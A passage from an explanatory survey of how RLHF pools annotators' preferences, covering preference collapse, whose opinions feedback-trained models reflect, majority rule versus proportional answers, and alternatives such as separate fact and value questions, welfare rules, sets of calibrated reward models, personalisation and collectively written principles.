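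Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for a loss that comes from the starting policy, whereas Halpern and colleagues use it for the narrowing that comes from strong optimisation. If the starting policy gives A a 1% chance, training with β = 1 raises it to only 1.5%, even though 60% of people prefer A. Weak optimisation can therefore leave a majority view rare if it was rare in the starting model.

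When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one at a time. If each token has a probability of one half, adding 20 tokens makes a response about a million times less likely. A model can word the same view in many ways, so a low probability for one response doesn't necessarily mean that the view has disappeared.

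Replacing the reward model with Nash learning doesn't guarantee that minority views survive. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) constructs a population in which each group has one favourite response and is indifferent among the rest. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the first group's favourite beats the second's by 52.5% to 47.5%, counting half of the indifferent people on each side, and it beats the third's by more. Without a penalty for leaving the starting policy, both reward-model training and Nash learning then always give the first group's favourite, even though 60% of people have a different favourite.

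### Keeping the policy spread out

The KL penalty in ordinary training combines two quantities:

KL = cross-entropy − entropy

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the policy's responses were under the starting policy. Raising β weakens the penalty on unlikely responses, but it also weakens the incentive to spread out. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* therefore gives them separate weights, a and b, and maximises

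average reward + a × entropy − b × cross-entropy

The best policy is then

optimal policy(y) ∝ starting policy(y)^(b/a) × exp(r(y)/a)

Ordinary training sets both a and b to 1/β. Setting a to 1 stops the policy from exaggerating the majority, and a small b reduces the pull of the starting policy. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, but the starting policy gives it only 10%:

| Method | Chance of A after training |
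|---|---|
| Ordinary, β = 1 | 14% |
| Ordinary, β = 10 | 87% |
| Separate weights, a = 1 and b = 0.1 | 55% |
| Separate weights, a = 1 and b = 0 | 60% |

Xiao and colleagues arrived at the last row independently and call it preference matching. The method worked poorly on real text because it rewards the policy for spreading probability across many responses, and nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to its own text. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was about 7 after ordinary training and 2,344 after preference matching.

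Their solution was to reward spread only among responses to which the starting policy gives a reasonably high probability, and to keep the ordinary penalty for the rest. This reduced the measured gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 1.16 to 0.68 for the small model and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Llama's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its answers more than doubled in length. The measure also uses the reward model as the standard, so it can't detect minority views that disappeared at an earlier stage.

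Matching the split in the labels isn't always desirable. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality. The paper suggests label noise is one reason. Annotators disagreed 37% of the time in its dataset, and if much of that was random error, favouring the majority corrects mistakes. However, the same β applies to questions of fact, such as doses, and questions of taste, such as tone. Xiao and colleagues say they need preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer, but developers would have to identify those prompts.

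### Whose views do models reflect?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine language models with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 means an identical spread of opinion. The table shows some results for two OpenAI models, davinci, which had no feedback training, and text-davinci-003, which did:

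| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The feedback-trained model was closer to liberals and high earners than to the other groups. But it was further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. It typically gave one answer more than 99% of the probability, while members of a real group rarely agree that much. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement among them.

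This looks like policy amplification, but the two models may also differ in their pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate it. A feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs gave results close to those of the company's models without feedback training, so feedback training doesn't always have this effect. The models without feedback training also represented people over 65 poorly. They had no annotators, so this gap can't be due to annotators' ages, even though OpenAI had reported that almost none of its InstructGPT annotators were that old. Older people may write less of the text that models learn from.

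*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tried to improve on earlier recruitment. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and included samples that matched the British and American censuses, and the researchers linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale later analysed what these participants wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some to hear unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety rules should be.

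These figures show what came to mind first, and people may not reject the values they left out. The average answer was 40 words long, and someone who asked only for truthfulness might also value politeness. Classifying the answers also required judgment, and two human coders reached a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

More recent models can often predict how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 estimate survey results for particular groups. It examined 382 differences between a group and its country that were too large to be sampling noise. In 14–20% of these cases, the models gave the group the national figure. When they gave a different figure, it was in the right direction 87–88% of the time.

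Acting as members of those groups seems harder. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models, including GPT-6-sol, answer eight survey questions as 640 fictional people. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the models got the direction of the difference right only 29 to 51 times. A model can therefore identify a disagreement between older and younger people without reproducing it. Neither study measured the views a model expresses when nobody mentions a group, so they don't show whether current models lean the same way as text-davinci-003.

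Even a clear lean in a model's answers would not show that pooling caused it. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) lists other possible causes, including the kinds of writing that dominate the training data, the choice of annotators and deliberate safety training. If a company's rules require a model to stay neutral on abortion, it will give neither side's answer, however the annotators voted. A model may also seem politically biased because it rejects a false claim that is popular with one party.

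Developers could find out where a view disappears by testing the model after each stage. If the model rarely expresses the view before feedback training, the pretraining data are probably responsible. If the reward model scores the view almost as high as its rival but the trained policy never expresses it, the view disappeared during optimisation. These tests need to measure the whole spread of opinion in a group, because checking only for the most common answer would miss a minority view's disappearance. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) measures this spread when comparing models before and after post-training.

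### When should a minority lose?

Some minority views are wrong or dangerous. If 20% of annotators believe that 6 grams of paracetamol a day is safe, a model shouldn't say so in a fifth of its answers. Santurkar and colleagues warn against making it a goal to match public opinion, since this could mean reproducing racist views. Popular views can also be unjust. Neuman points out that a population might strongly support a discriminatory policy, and that a model that resists it could be accused of ignoring human values.

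Majority rule can also be justified without assuming that the majority is right. If 60% of users prefer blunt answers, a policy that always gives them satisfies 60% of users. A policy that gives them 60% of the time satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Proportional answers therefore satisfy fewer people, though they could still be better overall if the minority cares more, which pooled comparisons can't show. Some decisions also need a single answer. A company can't sensibly decide whether to help with a dangerous request by drawing lots in proportion to its annotators' votes.

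The case for majority rule is stronger when different people lose on different questions. If people split 60–40 on each of bluntness, length and formality, and these preferences are unrelated, only 22% are in the majority on all three, so most people have to give something up. But about 6% are in the minority on all three. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a model may be fundamentally unsuitable for people like them. This group will be larger if tastes are correlated, as they may be among people who share a culture.

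Whether 99.97% is too high depends on what the labels express. In the earlier example of 100 independent annotators who are each right 60% of the time, a 60–40 vote gave odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, that the majority was right. The policy's odds for A are the same when β is 20. If A and B were answers to a factual question, 99.97% would be the right level of confidence, and a policy that gave the minority's answer 40% of the time would be wrong far too often.

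Even so, a minority belief can be right, as with the people who knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Keeping such beliefs is useful when we can check them. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* describes a hypothetical geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use one method and 40% use another, but only the second method works. One successful proof would show that the minority was right. A policy that kept the 60–40 split would almost certainly try the second method at least once in ten attempts. With β = 20, the chance of doing so in ten attempts is 0.3%.

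No proof or experiment can do the same for the 40% who prefer a sympathetic answer about paracetamol. If the model stops giving such answers, its accuracy on medical questions stays the same, and developers will learn what these users have lost only if they ask or the users complain.

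## Which methods keep the benefits of averaging without its costs?

Developers want errors about the paracetamol dose to cancel out, but they may not want 40% of users to lose the tone they prefer. A pooled reward model treats disagreements about dose and tone the same way. The four main alternatives each require someone to make a choice about values.

| Alternative | What developers do | What someone still has to choose |
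|---|---|---|
| Split the question | Ask about facts and values separately and pool each by its own rule | How much each quality counts |
| State the welfare rule | Learn each person's rewards and combine them by an explicit formula | The formula and the scales |
| Keep several models | Train models that disagree in the way people do | Which model answers whom |
| Write principles | Have people agree on a text that an AI system applies | What to do when principles conflict |

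### Asking about facts and values separately

In the first paracetamol example, the blunt answer with the right dose won by two labels to one, although only one of the three annotators liked its tone. If developers ask about dose and tone separately, they can rely on the nurse's knowledge for the dose and follow the two-to-one majority for a sympathetic tone. The best response would combine the two, but neither of the responses people compared did.

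Coyne argues that a better rule for merging labels isn't enough on its own, because the choice of annotators and the wording of the question have already shaped the labels. A question about a dose might begin "Given what you know", while a question about offensiveness might ask what most people would find offensive. Coyne doesn't test the proposal, but cites earlier work in which feedback on separate aspects outperformed overall judgments. Coyne answers the objection that someone must then weigh the aspects by arguing that any single reward already does so implicitly.

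Annotators also need to know which facts to assume. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people comparing a car's routes should assume the car will drive roughly as well as it could after the best possible training, not as well as a perfect driver would.

The closest test of splitting comes from outside RLHF. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote simple codes for clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content. For each code, they collected judgments of 2,000 images or texts, with 20 people per item in each of two conditions. In one condition, people reported which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any reported feature as a violation. In the other, people read the code and judged whether the item broke it.

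The first method yielded more violations than direct judgment under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. Telling people the setting, such as an office, didn't remove the gap. Models trained on the first method's labels also predicted more violations than people found when they judged directly.

Part of the gap may be arithmetic, since someone who wrongly reports each feature 5% of the time will report at least one of three in 14% of cases where none is present. But people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when judging violations. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that such judgments don't divide neatly into facts and a rule. A formula that combines separate labels for accuracy and safety might therefore reject responses that the same people would accept. The gap may be smaller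 for plain facts, such as whether a dose exceeds the standard maximum, than for features with no exact threshold, such as whether a dog is large.

Splitting also doesn't solve the problem in the treatment example, where a group that pooled its beliefs separately from its values rejected a response that every member preferred.

### Choosing a welfare rule

Developers could instead learn a reward rᵢ for each annotator and combine the rewards by a formula that anyone can inspect. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study this family:

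group reward = (1/α) × log(average of exp(α × rᵢ))

At α = 0 the rule is the plain average. As α falls, the result approaches the lowest reward in the group, and as α rises, it approaches the highest. Take the two earlier populations in which 60% of people gain 1 from a new response and the rest lose either 1 or 3:

| α | 40% lose 1 | 40% lose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward (α → −∞) | −1 | −3 |
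| −1 | −0.27 | −2.11 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Highest reward (α → ∞) | 1 | 1 |

The plain average accepts the response only in the first population, while α = −1 rejects it in both and α = 1 accepts it in both. In the first population, the decision changes at α = ln(2/3), about −0.41, so −0.3 accepts the response and −0.5 rejects it. No amount of feedback on responses can show which of these settings is right.

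Park and colleagues defend the family with six axioms. One is that moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one shouldn't lower the group's score. This rules out positive values of α. With α = 1, for example, two people with rewards of 0 and 2 score 1.43, and evening out their rewards to 1 each lowers the score to 1. They applied five settings of α to rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries, but reported only sample outputs.

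The formula also needs everyone's rewards on a common scale, a requirement that Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, set out to avoid. In an earlier example, one annotator rated responses A and B at 10 and 2, and two others rated them at 4 and 6. Suppose the policy can choose at random and gives A with probability p. The best p depends on the rule and sometimes on the scale:

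| Rule | Raw ratings | Each person rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | A 100% | A 0% |
| Highest minimum | A 40% | A 50% |
| Highest product of gains | A 33% | A 33% |

The last rule, from the mathematician John Nash's 1953 work on bargaining, chooses the p that maximizes the product of people's gains over their worst response. Here the gains are 8p, 2(1 − p) and 2(1 − p), and their product is largest at p = 1/3. Doubling one person's ratings doubles the product at every p, so the choice stays the same.

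But the product still depends on each person's worst response. Suppose we add the response C from the earlier example, which the first annotator rates 2 and the others rate 0. C is nobody's favourite, but it becomes the other two annotators' worst response. They now gain something even from A, and the rule gives A every time.

Alamdari and colleagues avoid scales by using only each person's ranking of the possible policies. One of their conditions lets any x% of the people rule out x% of the policies. In the example without C, the first annotator rules out every policy with p below 1/3, and the other two rule out every policy with p above 1/3, which leaves p = 1/3. However, they measure shares of policies by volume, which depends on the list of responses. If the list contained ten paraphrases of B, most possible policies would rarely give A, and the policy chosen by the same condition would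 give A only about 4% of the time. Measuring the space of policies would also be much harder for a language model than for a small decision problem.

### Probabilities as feedback

Park and colleagues also propose asking each annotator to divide 100% among the possible answers. They pool the resulting probabilities directly:

pooled probability of an answer ∝ (sum of Pᵢ(answer)^α)^(1/α)

With α = 1 this is linear pooling, and as α approaches 0 it becomes geometric pooling. Forecasters use the same formulas, but Park and colleagues describe the numbers as how much an annotator likes each answer, which makes them preferences.

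Real annotators might not read the question that way. Someone who gives a blunt answer 80% might mean they would choose it four times out of five, they like it much more, or they are 80% sure it is better for the user. Only the last is a belief. Two independent beliefs of 80% can justify 94%, as with the rain forecasts, but if two people would each choose the blunt answer four times out of five, their agreement is no reason to choose it more often. Developers would have to ask a more specific question before picking a pooling rule.

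Some of these rules are easy to manipulate. Suppose developers take the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescale the results to sum to 100%. One annotator honestly reports 60% for A and 40% for B, and everyone else reports 20% and 80%. The lowest figures are 20% for A and 40% for B, so A gets about 33%. If the first annotator instead reports about 87% and 13%, A gets the 60% they wanted, however many others report 20% and 80%.

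Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the loss their reports cause others, measured as distance from the pooled answer. They prove that honest reporting is then everyone's best strategy. Unlike scoring a forecast, this doesn't require a later event to check the reports against. But the proof assumes that everyone trades distance against money at the same rate, and therefore that there is a common scale for how much people care.

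### Keeping several reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of weighted reward models. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer one matches the share of annotators who do. Three models with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B reproduce the Condorcet cycle exactly, which no single reward can do.

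The set of models can be small. Suppose we build k models, each copying the preferences of an annotator drawn at random. If a share p of the population prefers one response, the share in the sample has variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some set of 25 models has an average squared error of 0.01 or less, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove the models that disagree most with the population with only a limited loss of calibration. The criterion for removal is disagreement alone, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous views from unusual tastes.

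In practice the researchers had no individual preferences to copy. They trained up to eight models on each of four datasets, with each new model correcting the error the earlier ones left. On new prompts, two to four models together matched the annotators' split better than any single reward could, and the gains tapered off around six.

This comparison is easier to pass than it sounds, because it treats a single reward as predicting 100% for whichever response it scores higher. If the majority's share of the labels is m, the squared error of that prediction is at least (1 − m)², while predicting an even split has an error of (m − ½)². The difference is

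(1 − m)² − (m − ½)² = ¾ − m

On average, m was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so predicting 50% for every pair would also have beaten the best single reward on both datasets. The result is more informative for a set of Reddit summaries, where m averaged 84%. In the fourth dataset m averaged 76%, but the labels came from models' scores rather than from people.

Matching how people split on every pair also doesn't guarantee that the models resemble real people. Groups with different rankings can split the same way on every pair, so a set of models could be perfectly calibrated and still contain only viewpoints that nobody holds.

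Developers then have to decide how to use the models. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, merging the answers into one, letting users pick a model, or choosing a model at random for each request. Random choice would preserve both blunt and sympathetic answers, but it would be a bad way to answer a question about a medication dose.

### A model for each user

Personalisation goes further and fits a reward function to each person. To save data, most methods learn a few shared reward functions from everyone's labels, then learn only a short list of weights on those functions for each person. Park and colleagues tested a version of this on the five most active annotators in a dataset of summaries, using 5,373 training comparisons from each. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, personal weights predicted these people's choices significantly better than one pooled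 reward function. Sorting the five people into two clusters also worked.

Ordinary users won't make thousands of comparisons. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) reports that other researchers needed as few as ten to fit a new user's weights. Whether ten are enough depends on how consistent people are and how many tastes matter. Suppose a user gives their usual answer 80% of the time. Ten comparisons about bluntness alone would identify the user's taste 98% of the time. If the ten had to cover five unrelated tastes, with two comparisons each, each guess would be right 80% of the time, and all five would be right only 33% of the time.

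A model of one person contains random errors that would cancel out across a thousand annotators. The warning in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* therefore applies more strongly to a reward built from ten answers.

Personalisation can also lead a model to treat a false belief as a preference. A reward fitted to the person who thinks 6 grams of paracetamol is safe would favour answers that agree. Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of models partly because they think extreme personalisation could reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarisation, but they don't measure any of these effects. If developers first separated facts from values, they could personalise the tone of an answer and still tell everyone the same safe dose.

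Freedman instead uses personal rewards as a jury. A language model drafts several responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Only rankings count, so scoring on a larger scale gives a juror no extra influence. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round, because adding near-copies of a response doesn't change the result. In a simulation with jurors representing the moral outlooks of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the choice of jurors and voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The shared reward functions stay fixed, so developers can add jurors as values change without retraining the whole system.

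### Averaging rewards or mixing policies

If developers have separate rewards, they can average them and train one policy, which corresponds to geometric pooling. Alternatively, they can train a policy for each reward and choose among the policies at random, which corresponds to linear pooling.

The best policy for person i is πᵢ ∝ starting policy × exp(β × rᵢ). If we replace rᵢ with a weighted average of everyone's rewards, and the weights sum to one, we get

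starting policy × exp(β × (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)) ∝ π₁^w₁ × … × πₙ^wₙ

The right side is the geometric pool of the individual policies. Choosing a policy at random with the same weights gives the linear pool, w₁π₁ + … + wₙπₙ.

Suppose one person's policy gives a blunt, a sympathetic and a compromise answer with the probabilities in the first row, and another person's gives them with those in the second:

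| | Blunt | Sympathetic | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's policy | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Person 2's policy | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Mixing policies | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
| Averaging rewards | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Averaging rewards makes the compromise more than three times as likely as it is under either person's own policy. An answer with probability 0.90 under one policy and 0.01 under the other has a geometric mean of only about 0.095, slightly above the compromise's 0.09 under both. Mixing the policies keeps each person's favourite common but leaves the compromise rare.

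Suppose one of 20 equally weighted policies gives a dangerous answer 99.99% of the time and the other 19 give it 0.01% of the time. Mixing the policies would produce that answer in about 5% of responses, while averaging their rewards would produce it in about 0.025%. But averaging rewards could also suppress a harmless answer that only one person wants. Developers could therefore mix policies for tone and average rewards for safety, but they would have to decide which questions count as safety questions.

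The identity holds only if developers learn each person's reward separately. A reward fitted to pooled labels generally isn't the average of people's rewards, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel.

Sometimes a pooling rule arises without anyone choosing it. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies models that each train on their own preference data while observing one another. Penalising a model in training for departing from each neighbour's policy is equivalent to penalising it for departing from the neighbours' geometric pool. Rewarding it for beating its neighbours' responses is equivalent to rewarding it for beating responses drawn from their linear pool. Vojnović asks whose preferences the network ends up following. Researchers who study opinion pooling usually ask whether people converge on the truth,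 but in this setting there is no truth to find.

When the penalty depends on the neighbours but the rewards are fixed, the models converge on the response with the highest total of influence × β × reward across models, unless there is a tie. Influence is a model's long-run share of the network's attention. If each follower gives a central model twice the weight that the central model gives all its followers together, the central model has two-thirds of the influence, however many followers it has. A developer can also increase a model's effect on the result by scaling up its rewards.

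Suppose one model has a quarter of the influence and prefers A to B by 6, while two others share the rest and each prefer B by 1. With equal β, the weighted preferences are 1.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins. If training instead uses both the neighbours' policies and comparisons with their responses, the strong preference counts for no more than a win with probability 1, and B comes out ahead.

Vojnović tested the first rule with three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different quality in HelpSteer2. The test used prompts for which the weighted and unweighted totals favoured different responses. After 25 rounds, the group favoured the response the theory predicted on 94% of these prompts in one arrangement and 93% in another. The test tracked only the models' choice between two fixed responses and didn't examine whether the weights were fair.

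### Agreeing on written principles

People can also pool their values before training by writing a constitution together. Coyne describes a variant of constitutional AI called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a group of people, rather than the developer, picks the principles. The group is chosen because it is representative or has another source of legitimacy. In another variant, Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles from annotators' labels.

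Written principles can include reasons, which preference comparisons leave out. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two communities that disagree about free speech. One values it because it helps people find the truth, and the other would limit harmful speech to protect people's dignity and safety. The communities can debate those reasons, but a preference dataset records only that they rank the options differently.

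Voting on principles one at a time can still produce a set of principles that nobody wants, just as a response can win a majority on every criterion even though every annotator rejects it. For example, three restrictions on medical answers might each pass by two votes to one, even if everyone thinks the three together would make the model too cautious.

Even unanimous principles don't settle every case. People who prefer the blunt answer about paracetamol and people who prefer the sympathetic one may all support "be clear" and "be kind". An AI system comparing the two answers has to interpret "kind" and weigh it against "clear". Coyne notes that it draws on its pretraining data to interpret such words, so the disagreement that the drafters avoided comes up again, and they have no vote on it. Adding the rule "clarity comes first" would settle this case in favour of the people who prefer the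 blunt answer.

Edelman and colleagues argue that vague principles fail in new contexts and need constant patching. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They propose giving values more structure than plain text has, but say this approach is still mostly theoretical. For now, the developer will probably write each patch unless the group that chose the principles meets again.
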